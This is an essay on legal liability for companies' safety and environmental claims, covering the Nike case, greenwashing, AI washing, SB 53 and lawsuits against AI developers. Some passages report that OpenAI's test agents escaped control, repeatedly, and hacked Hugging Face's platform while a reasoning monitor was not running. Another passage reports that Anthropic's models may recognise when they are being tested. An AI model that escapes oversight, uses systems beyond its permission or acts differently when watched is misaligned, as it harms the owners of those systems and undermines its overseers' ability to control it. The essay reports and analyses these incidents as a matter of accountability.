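Critics can quote a company's claims of good conduct in court as well as in the press. Most such claims are too vague to be unlawful, but a company risks liability when it makes a factual claim that misleads its audience and matters to a decision, such as whether to buy a product or a share. Regulators have applied this test to environmental claims for decades, and more recently to exaggerated claims about AI. In 2026 state officials began using it against AI developers' claims about safety, in cases that are still at an early stage.

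### When a claim becomes unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Securities law has a similar test, but there a statement or omission is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

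Four invented sentences from an AI developer show how much depends on the wording.

| Sentence | Type | When it could be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Vague praise | Hardly ever, because nobody can prove it false |
| "An outside laboratory tested this model for biological-weapons risk before release." | Checkable fact | If no laboratory did, or if it tested a different version |
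| "We will stop training any model that passes our danger threshold." | Promise | If the company did not intend to keep it |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | Opinion | If the company did not believe it, or hid facts that undermine it |

Lawyers call a vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" puffery. A specific claim such as "an outside laboratory tested our model" can mislead even if it is literally true. A reader would reasonably assume from it that the testing had been adequate, even if the laboratory had only two days with the model and complained that this was too short.

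A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement, because the company may have meant to keep it and later changed its mind. Anyone suing over the third sentence would normally need evidence of what managers intended when they made the promise, such as an email admitting that they would never stop. The fourth sentence states an opinion, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in share-offering documents can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. For example, the words "we believe" would not protect the developer if its safety team had advised against release.

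### Nike v. Kasky

In the mid-1990s, journalists and campaigners reported that workers in the Asian factories making Nike's shoes were underpaid, exposed to toxic chemicals and sometimes beaten. Nike answered with press releases, newspaper advertisements, and letters to editors, university presidents and athletic directors. It also hired Andrew Young, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, to inspect factories. He found no widespread mistreatment, and Nike bought full-page advertisements to publicise his report.

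Marc Kasky, a campaigner in San Francisco, sued Nike in 1998 under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. He alleged that Nike had falsely claimed that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were safe from physical and sexual abuse. He also disputed its claim that its factories obeyed local laws on pay, hours and safety. Kasky relied partly on a leaked audit that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had carried out for Nike at a factory in Vietnam. The auditors had found unlawfully long hours and chemical fumes far above the legal limit. Kasky did not claim that Nike had misled him into buying anything, but at the time California let anyone bring such a case on behalf of the public.

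The courts first had to decide whether Nike's statements were political speech or advertising. The American constitution strongly protects political debate, including many false statements made in it, but does not protect misleading advertising. Nike argued that it had been taking part in a political debate about globalisation, and two lower courts agreed.

In 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the message. Nike sold shoes, it was addressing customers and people who influenced them (universities buy a lot of sportswear), and it was describing its own operations. The majority reasoned that Nike could check facts about its own factories more easily than anyone else. The ruling left Nike free to argue about globalisation in general.

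Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that the ruling put Nike at a disadvantage in the debate, because its critics could make mistakes without much fear of a lawsuit while Nike had to get every fact right. The majority's best reply is that Nike knew what it paid for and what its auditors had told it, and its critics mostly did not.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the case had reached the court too early. Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor wanted to decide it, probably in Nike's favour, because they thought suits by ideological opponents would discourage companies from making true statements. Three months later Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, so no court decided whether Nike's claims about the factories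 were true.

Suits like Kasky's are now much harder to bring because in 2004 California voters limited private cases under these laws to people who have lost money or property. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

The ruling gives companies another reason to change the subject when activists attack them. If Nike had answered its critics by announcing a real donation to a children's hospital, Kasky would have had nothing to sue over. Denying a charge in detail is legally riskier, although more useful to anyone who wants to know whether the charge is true.

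### Greenwashing law in late 2026

American regulators mostly apply general laws on deception to environmental claims. The FTC's 2012 Green Guides advise companies not to call a product "eco-friendly" without explaining why, since consumers may read far more into the word than the company can prove. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law but are not law themselves.

Securities law applies when environmental or social claims could influence investors. The drinks company Keurig said in annual reports that its tests had shown its coffee pods could be effectively recycled. It did not mention that two large recycling companies had raised serious doubts about accepting the pods. In 2024 it paid $1.5 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

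In January 2019, a dam owned by Vale, a Brazilian mining company, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and then assuring investors, partly through its sustainability reports, that its dams were safe. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. A company can therefore face a securities case over claims in a sustainability report, even if the report looks like public relations.

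The European Union has stricter rules for consumer advertising. Under Directive 2024/825, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, companies may not describe a product as "green" or "environmentally friendly" unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. They also may not use sustainability labels they invented themselves, or claim that a product is climate neutral because they have paid to reduce emissions elsewhere.

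The directive also requires a company that advertises an environmental goal, such as becoming carbon neutral by 2040, to have a public and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and to have an independent expert check its progress regularly. A company without such a plan breaks the EU rule even if it sincerely intends to reach the goal, whereas in the United States a critic would usually have to prove that the company never meant to reach it.

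A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by requiring companies to have their environmental claims verified before publishing them. The European Commission proposed it in 2023, but in June 2025 said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that it would burden some 30 million very small businesses. Negotiators called off their final meeting, and the proposal has not become law. European authorities therefore still judge most claims after companies have made them.

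### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or the abilities of its AI products. The SEC brought its first cases under that name in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia had not built any such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

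Later cases have involved people doing work that a company credited to software. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, whose AI system for taking drive-through orders needed human help with most of them. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

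The FTC has brought similar cases on behalf of consumers. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" but had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, it was 53% accurate in independent tests.

Investors and customers also sue. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors continue suing the lender Upstart over specific claims about how well its AI model judged borrowers, but dismissed its vaguer boasts as puffery. In 2025 Apple's customers and shareholders sued it over AI features for Siri that it had advertised but not delivered.

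Claims about an AI system's safety are harder to test in court than the claims in these cases, which all concern what a product can do. Workado's customers could have tested its detector on a few hundred essays and counted the mistakes, but no similar test can show that a model will never escape its developer's control. A buyer can also use a seemingly safe product for years without learning that the developer's safeguards were poor. The people harmed may be strangers to the company, and they may not have relied on its advertising. Hugging Face, for example, was not relying on an advertisement when OpenAI's agents hacked its AI platform in July 2026.

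### SB 53's rule on false statements

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

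A "catastrophic" risk here is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that falsely advertised a chatbot as suitable for children would probably not break this law, though it could break others.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will apply to them. They must follow the framework, and they may not mislead the public about whether they are doing so. If one of these developers put the promise to stop training (the third sentence in the table above) in its framework and then carried on training, the state could therefore fine it even if its managers had intended to keep the promise.

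The fine may not worry such a developer much. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue for it. An earlier version of the bill capped the fine at $10 million and had no exemption for good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

#### The accusation against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025, accuses the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it rates each new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI has not published these ratings for any major model released since, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to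 Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on a Fortune story.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no separate assessment of loss of control.

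If OpenAI never assigned the levels, even privately, it will find it hard to argue that it followed its own framework. If it did assign them privately, a court would have to decide whether its published summaries were enough under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, together with the results. For now this is an allegation by a campaign group that has no power to bring the case itself.

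### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under public nuisance law and the same unfair competition law that Kasky had used against Nike. Neither claim comes directly under SB 53's rule on false statements. The unfair competition law, which is older than SB 53, covers misleading statements about any kind of risk and has no exemption for good faith.

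According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He says the company meanwhile ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

OpenAI itself announced in July that its models had carried out the attack, and it told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

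To win on deception, the state will have to prove more than carelessness. It needs particular statements, with dates, that the court can compare with how OpenAI was running its tests at the time. Some of that evidence is already public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, quotes the company's admission that the software monitoring its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". That looks inconsistent with a claim of constant oversight, unless OpenAI was supervising the tests in some other way. The coalition also notes that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them was unnecessary. Any assurance the company gave after that date will be harder to defend.

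OpenAI could argue that nobody bought or used ChatGPT because of what the company said about testing unreleased models. Bonta's public nuisance claim avoids that problem because it depends on the danger to the public, not on what OpenAI said.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, The Vanguard USA reports. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026),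 Pusateri denies that the company stonewalled and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which had repeated misleading marketing claims about its pelvic implants in many thousands of communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and to change how it tests models.

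The case could be useful even if it ends without a large penalty. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before a trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. But Myrow adds that this won't happen if the case settles first, as Nike's did.

### The other states and the FTC

Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over what it told ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the suit's grounds. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want courts to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety.

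These states allege that OpenAI misled users about whether it had tested the chatbot adequately. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Materiality should be easier to prove here than in California's case, because a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers could easily influence a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use it.

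The FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed that it concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed Axios source, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and records of security incidents. The FTC would need both to compare what the companies advertised with what happened.

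Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC has not said whether its inquiry has found any violation. Even if it finds one, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

### Promises OpenAI made to attorneys general

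Some of OpenAI's safety promises are binding for a different reason. In 2025 the company needed approval from the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. That September the two officials wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and told it that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

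They let the change go ahead in October in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, is that directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can also stop the release of a model. OpenAI made these commitments to officials, so it can break one without misleading any customer.

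There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the Not For Private Gain coalition found no public sign that the non-profit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI also had to appoint, within a year of the change, a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board. It had not done so when the coalition published its report in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

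The coalition suspects that the events before the Hugging Face attack show weak oversight, but acknowledges that it does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Both attorneys general can ask OpenAI instead of guessing. The public will have to wait for the company's first annual report on its mission, which is another of the 20 concessions.

### What Anthropic must tell its shareholders

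Anthropic took on new duties when it sold shares to the public. Mint reported that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an $81.3 billion offering. A day earlier, a group of critics had accused the company, in a statement called "MisAnthropic", of using its reputation for safety to win investors' trust. To make that argument in court, an investor would have to identify a false or misleading statement.

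A company selling shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed. They do not have to prove that the company knew. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked with reasonable care, but the company can't. For an investor who still holds the shares, the basic measure of damages per share is

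damages = (price paid or offering price, whichever is lower) − value when the investor sues.

Suppose a company offers shares at $100 and an investor buys one on the market for $120. If the share is worth $70 when she sues, she can claim $30, unless the company proves that some of the fall had another cause.

Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. Courts still consider specific warnings, so a company going public has good reason to include many. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October had 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. In an earlier version of the filing, the company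 also admitted that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

Section 11 thus encourages a company to publish the unflattering facts that its advertisements leave out, but it works imperfectly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that Anthropic still played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A filing can do this and still list many risks, because most of the list repeats standard warnings that are easy to include. A warning can even mislead. If a company writes that its models "could" break into other people's systems and conceals that they already have, investors may sue over the word "could". Anthropic had announced some such break-ins before it filed, which would make concealment harder to allege.

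Anthropic must also now publish regular financial reports. Investors can sue over misleading statements made elsewhere, including in interviews and essays, if they can show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They generally can't sue over silence alone. Wang and Soni report that the version they saw did not give Anthropic's spending on safety research. The company had said separately that such work took about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. This figure can be checked, and it could mislead investors if the week was unusual and Anthropic knew it.

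### Deterring false claims without discouraging true ones

A false claim pays if a company expects to gain more from it than it expects to lose in court. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from a false safety claim and has a 20% chance of being held liable. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, its expected loss is at most $200,000, so the law will not deter it. A penalty of $60 million would raise the expected loss to $12 million and would probably deter the developer.

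A larger penalty can also deter an honest company from making true statements. If a true statement is worth $1 million to the company and there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly call it misleading and impose a $60 million penalty, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and the company does better to say nothing. Halving the chance of such a mistake would cut the expected loss to $600,000, making the statement worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they suggest that making legal decisions more accurate matters as much as making penalties bigger.

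SB 53's good-faith exemption is one way to protect honest speakers, although dishonest ones will try to use it too. Some people think it protects too little. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that any rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason not to discuss that risk. Nike similarly held back its next responsibility report after losing in the California Supreme Court.

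Frontier developers can't stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish a report with each new model, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The rule against misleading claims is more likely to discourage interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Developers can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. Not For Private Gain describes the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 as a weaker version of the company's older policy.

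Liability is least likely to silence honest companies when it covers facts about what they have already done. A developer that says an outside laboratory tested its model can prove it with a contract and a report, and one that says it monitored a test has the logs. But a researcher who publicly estimates a 10% chance of disaster can't prove that forecast, and neither can a colleague who estimates 1%. Strict liability for such estimates would mostly encourage people to keep them private, so the good-faith exemption is more valuable for forecasts than for claims about tests and monitoring.

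## Saying less: silence about commitments

A company can decline to answer a critic, keep quiet about its good conduct, or drop a promise without telling anyone. Greenhushing properly means keeping quiet about real environmental commitments or achievements, though people often use the word for all three behaviors. They can look the same to outsiders because in each case the company says nothing.

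| Silence | Invented example | What an outsider would need to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer a critic | A detergent maker ignores questions about phosphates in a river | Only the unanswered question, though learning the truth takes a water sample |
| Greenhushing | It halves the phosphates in its detergent and tells nobody | Its recipes or purchase records |
| Quietly withdrawing a promise | It deletes a pledge to remove phosphates by 2030 | An old copy of the web page, and purchase records to see whether the work stopped |

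Silence about a commitment can also hide whether the company still keeps it. If the detergent maker deletes its pledge, it may be greenhushing, meaning that it still removes phosphates but no longer says so, or it may have abandoned the promise.

### Why a company would hide something good

Good conduct can win a company customers and staff, but announcing it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. King and McDonnell found that companies with more announcements of good deeds faced more boycotts. An announcement can also expose a company to lawsuits, and to attacks from politicians who dislike the cause. Let g be the credit a company expects from an announcement, p the chance that critics will call it a hypocrite, h the damage if they do, and c the other expected costs. The company gains from announcing only if

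g > p × h + c.

Suppose a hotel chain has cut its water use by a third. It expects that announcing the cut would earn it 5 units of credit, but that it would lose 20 if it were accused of hypocrisy and 1 in other ways. If the chance of an accusation is 10%, the expected loss is 3, so the chain would announce the cut. If a newspaper first reported that one of its hotels had been dumping sewage, and the chance rose to 40%, the expected loss would be 9 and the chain would say nothing, even though its water use hadn't changed.

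Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which selects companies for their environmental and social performance. Some members did not advertise their membership, even though it works as a certification, and Carlos and Lewis explain their silence as a way to avoid looking hypocritical. Because the index publishes its own list of members, researchers can tell a company that kept quiet about its membership from one that never qualified.

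This seems to conflict with McDonnell and King's finding that companies announce more good deeds after a boycott. The findings may differ because McDonnell and King counted announcements about any good cause. A sustainability certificate draws attention to a company's pollution in a way that a gift to an orchestra doesn't. A company under attack may therefore talk more about its charity and less about its record on the disputed practice, even if that record is good.

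Companies may also keep quiet about environmental programmes that would please customers because the news could displease investors. If a programme is expensive, investors may suspect that managers are spending shareholders' money on their own favourite causes. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) cites two studies in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary cuts in emissions.

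### Utilities that understated their cuts

Kim and Lyon tested whether companies understate their environmental performance as well as exaggerate it. They call understatement brownwashing. They studied 54 American electricity companies that reported greenhouse gas cuts to a voluntary government register between 1995 and 2003, which gave 396 yearly observations.

The register's loose rules let a company report on its whole business or on one project, and choose the baseline for measuring a cut. But the same companies had to tell the federal energy regulator how much fuel they burned. A company officer and an outside accountant certified those figures, and false ones could bring heavy penalties. Power stations at the time had no practical way to capture carbon, so Kim and Lyon could calculate emissions from the fuel. They multiplied the energy in each fuel by its carbon content, then by 3.7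 to convert carbon to carbon dioxide.

In an invented example, a utility switches 0.1 quadrillion British thermal units of fuel from coal to natural gas. With the study's carbon figures of 25.97 million tons per quadrillion units for coal and 14.47 for gas, its emissions fall from about 9.6 million tons to about 5.4 million, a cut of roughly 4.3 million. The study's measure compares the reported cut, R, with the actual cut, A:

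X = (R − A) / R.

X is about 0.3 if the utility reports a cut of 6 million tons, which overstates the actual cut, and about −0.4 if it reports 3 million, which understates it.

On average, companies overstated their cuts by 2.5%, and the most common error was close to zero. Many reports were fairly accurate, but a good number overstated the cuts and a good number understated them.

Companies whose output was growing tended to exaggerate. Kim and Lyon reason that a growing utility needs permits for new plants and hopes a green reputation will help it with regulators. Understatement was more common in states that had deregulated their electricity markets. Regulators there no longer guaranteed a return on investment, so managers had to worry more about shareholders. Low profits also made understatement more likely, but only in deregulated states. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*,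 Lyon concludes that companies tailor what they say to whichever audience is watching them most closely.

Environmental groups seemed to make companies report more accurately. In a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, one extra percentage point of growth was associated with "63.2% more" greenwashing. With average membership, the figure was 22.6%. These sizes are hard to take literally. If they are percentages of the reported cut, ten extra points of growth would produce an exaggeration more than six times as large as that cut. Comparing the two figures is more useful, and suggests that average membership removed about two-thirds of the effect of growth. It removed only about three-tenths of the effect of low profits on understatement.

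It is also unclear how much of the understatement was deliberate. A utility's emissions fall when it sells less electricity, and its managers may not see that as an achievement to report. A growing company could accurately report a saving from one project while its total emissions rose, and the measure would count this as exaggeration. Kim and Lyon controlled for changes in emissions and found that whether companies reported by project or for the whole company made no significant difference. That makes a purely mechanical explanation less likely, but the fuel records still can't show what managers intended.

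The study also leaves out companies that reported nothing. Kim and Lyon's earlier research found that the register's participants as a group increased their emissions while reporting cuts, whereas companies that stayed out reduced theirs.

### Less talk or less work

Since 2025, American companies have had stronger political reasons to say less about climate and diversity. Consultancies have published surveys in which managers say their companies are talking less but continuing the work. These surveys are weak evidence because managers choose whether to answer and have good reason to say the work continues, and because the consultancies sell advice on sustainability. The surveys also can't identify companies that have cut their programmes but say otherwise.

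Several prominent companies openly cut the work itself as well. In February 2025 the oil company BP reduced its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year and increased its spending on oil and gas. This was not greenhushing, because BP announced the change to investors as its new strategy.

Banks are harder to judge, because a bank could leave a climate alliance to avoid political attacks and still lend in the same way. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Wells Fargo, one of the six, dropped its own 2050 target a few weeks later, so it had changed a goal and not only its publicity. An outsider would need lending records to tell whether any of the banks changed what they financed.

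The retailer Target ended its diversity goals in January 2025 and said it would stop taking part in outside surveys on diversity, including one run by the Human Rights Campaign, a gay and transgender rights group. The decision led to a boycott by customers who wanted the goals back. Leaving the surveys also removed one way for outsiders to check whether Target was still doing some of its diversity work.

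These cases were chosen because they made news, and companies that quietly kept up their efforts would not have. They show that companies sometimes cut their efforts when they cut publicity, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need something like Kim and Lyon's fuel records for many companies, such as emissions data checked by an outside body or hiring and pay figures that companies must file by law. Without such records, researchers can't distinguish a company that hides good work from one that has done none.

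### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points to commitments Google had made at the White House in July 2023, including one to publish reports on all major new models, with their safety evaluations. Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These required it to be open about its safety testing, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models.

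The documents arrived in stages.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model without a safety report |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Said the report was missing because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety |
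| 28 April | Added a 17-page document with specific test results, mentioning outside testers but not naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |

According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the Gemini product, said that Google made "experimental" releases in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the finished product came out. This defence would have been more reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, because Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, saying that it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible.

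Google said it had finished its safety tests by 25 March. If so, its silence about them resembled greenhushing, because the company had done something creditable and not published it. But unlike most hotel chains that keep quiet about their water use, Google had promised to report its tests, so the delay broke that promise no matter how good the tests were. Outsiders also could not check whether the tests had been finished, since the only record of them was Google's.

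Reporters also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined this one. Nolan and Kahn found that Google did not address the question in its statement, although it had given the institute earlier Gemini models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, says in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that none of the later reports included an answer either.

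#### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to the head of Google DeepMind, the London-based developer of Gemini. The signatories came from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter, which now lists 63 names, calls the release a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when.

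Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March.

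Google had described the institute's checks as "part of our development process", which most people would take to mean that the checks came before the public could use the model. The statement may be literally true, since Google was still developing the model in April, but it was a poor answer to critics whose complaint was about testing before release.

The letter's weakest charge concerns the timing of the reports. The passages it cites from the Seoul commitments require openness about testing but set no publication date, so Google could argue that a report three weeks late still met them. The charge about outside testers is stronger, because Google had agreed to explain their role but for about five months did not say whether the British government had a role. Google might still answer that it had promised to describe its general practice, not every test of every model. PauseAI itself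 accuses the company of breaking the spirit of one commitment and the explicit terms of another.

Google met part of the letter's third demand by naming the testers, though it gave no exact dates. Its published replies did not accept the letter's definition of deployment or offer a timetable. Pressure from a critic probably led Google to name the testers, since it had not answered the same question in April, but the tests had already happened.

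Other AI developers had similar or worse delays. TIME notes that OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. Elon Musk's xAI had still published no report on Grok 4, which it released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said that his group chose Google because it was nearby.

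### Promises removed from websites

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of commitments it had made at the White House in 2023, under an agreement that Google also signed. The commitments included sharing information about AI risks with governments and other companies, and researching bias and discrimination. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, so the removal looked to some critics like a quiet retreat.

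Anthropic told the technology news site TechCrunch that it remained committed to the pledges. It said its transparency pages still described the work it had done to meet them, and it would add a section showing where that work matched the pledges.

If this is accurate, Anthropic had stopped displaying a promise that it was still keeping, which is close to greenhushing. The explanation is plausible, because removing a list from a website does not cancel an agreement with the government, and the full text was still available elsewhere. But Anthropic gave this explanation only after the Midas Project had drawn attention to the missing list. Outsiders could prove that the list had been removed by comparing the page with an archived copy, but to find out whether the company was still sharing information about risks, they would have had to ask its intended recipients.

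The timing is weak evidence of a political motive. A company that expected hostility from the new administration might well hide its links with the old one, but companies also reorganise their websites for routine reasons. Whatever the motive, readers who visited the site that week could not find a single list of Anthropic's promises, and without such a list it is harder for the public to notice when a company breaks a promise.

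A month earlier, in February 2025, Google did withdraw a commitment. Since 2018 its AI principles had listed uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The new version had no such list. Google published a blog post about its approach the same day, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI, but readers had to compare the two versions to see what had been removed. Unlike Anthropic, Google did not say that the old pledge still held. Removing the list ended Google's promise not to build weapons, but it doesn't prove that the company then built any.

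Developers can also weaken a promise openly, by publishing a revised safety framework and explaining the changes. Critics may dislike the result just as much, but they can quote the company's reasons and dispute those reasons. When a company deletes a page without announcing it, somebody has to notice before critics can respond. The Midas Project was able to notice because it monitors developers' websites, much as Sierra Club members seem to have monitored the utilities.

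## What AI developers say when their safety record is criticised

Google took three weeks to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic explained its missing list of commitments only after a watchdog noticed. But when critics attack AI developers openly, the developers usually reply within days. Unlike the boycotted companies, they mostly address the subject of the criticism, which is safety, so it is harder to notice when they answer a question about one safety practice by describing another.

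Some critics call this safety-washing, which means making an AI developer's safety practice look better than it is. To support the charge, they need to show that the developer's practice falls short of its claims. A developer that openly takes large risks may be reckless, but it isn't safety-washing.

The episodes below all drew wide attention, so they may not show how developers answer smaller complaints.

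| Criticism | Reply | Interval | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: open letter calls for a pause in training | OpenAI post on its approach to safety | About a week | Description of good practices, without mentioning the letter |
| May 2024: Jan Leike criticises OpenAI after resigning | Altman agrees there is more to do | Same day | Acknowledgement, then praise of the company's record |
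| June 2024: "right to warn" letter | OpenAI says it is proud of its record | A day | Praise of its record, and a concession it had already made |
| August 2025: the Raine family sues OpenAI | Post on how ChatGPT treats users in distress | Same day | Acknowledgement and promised changes |
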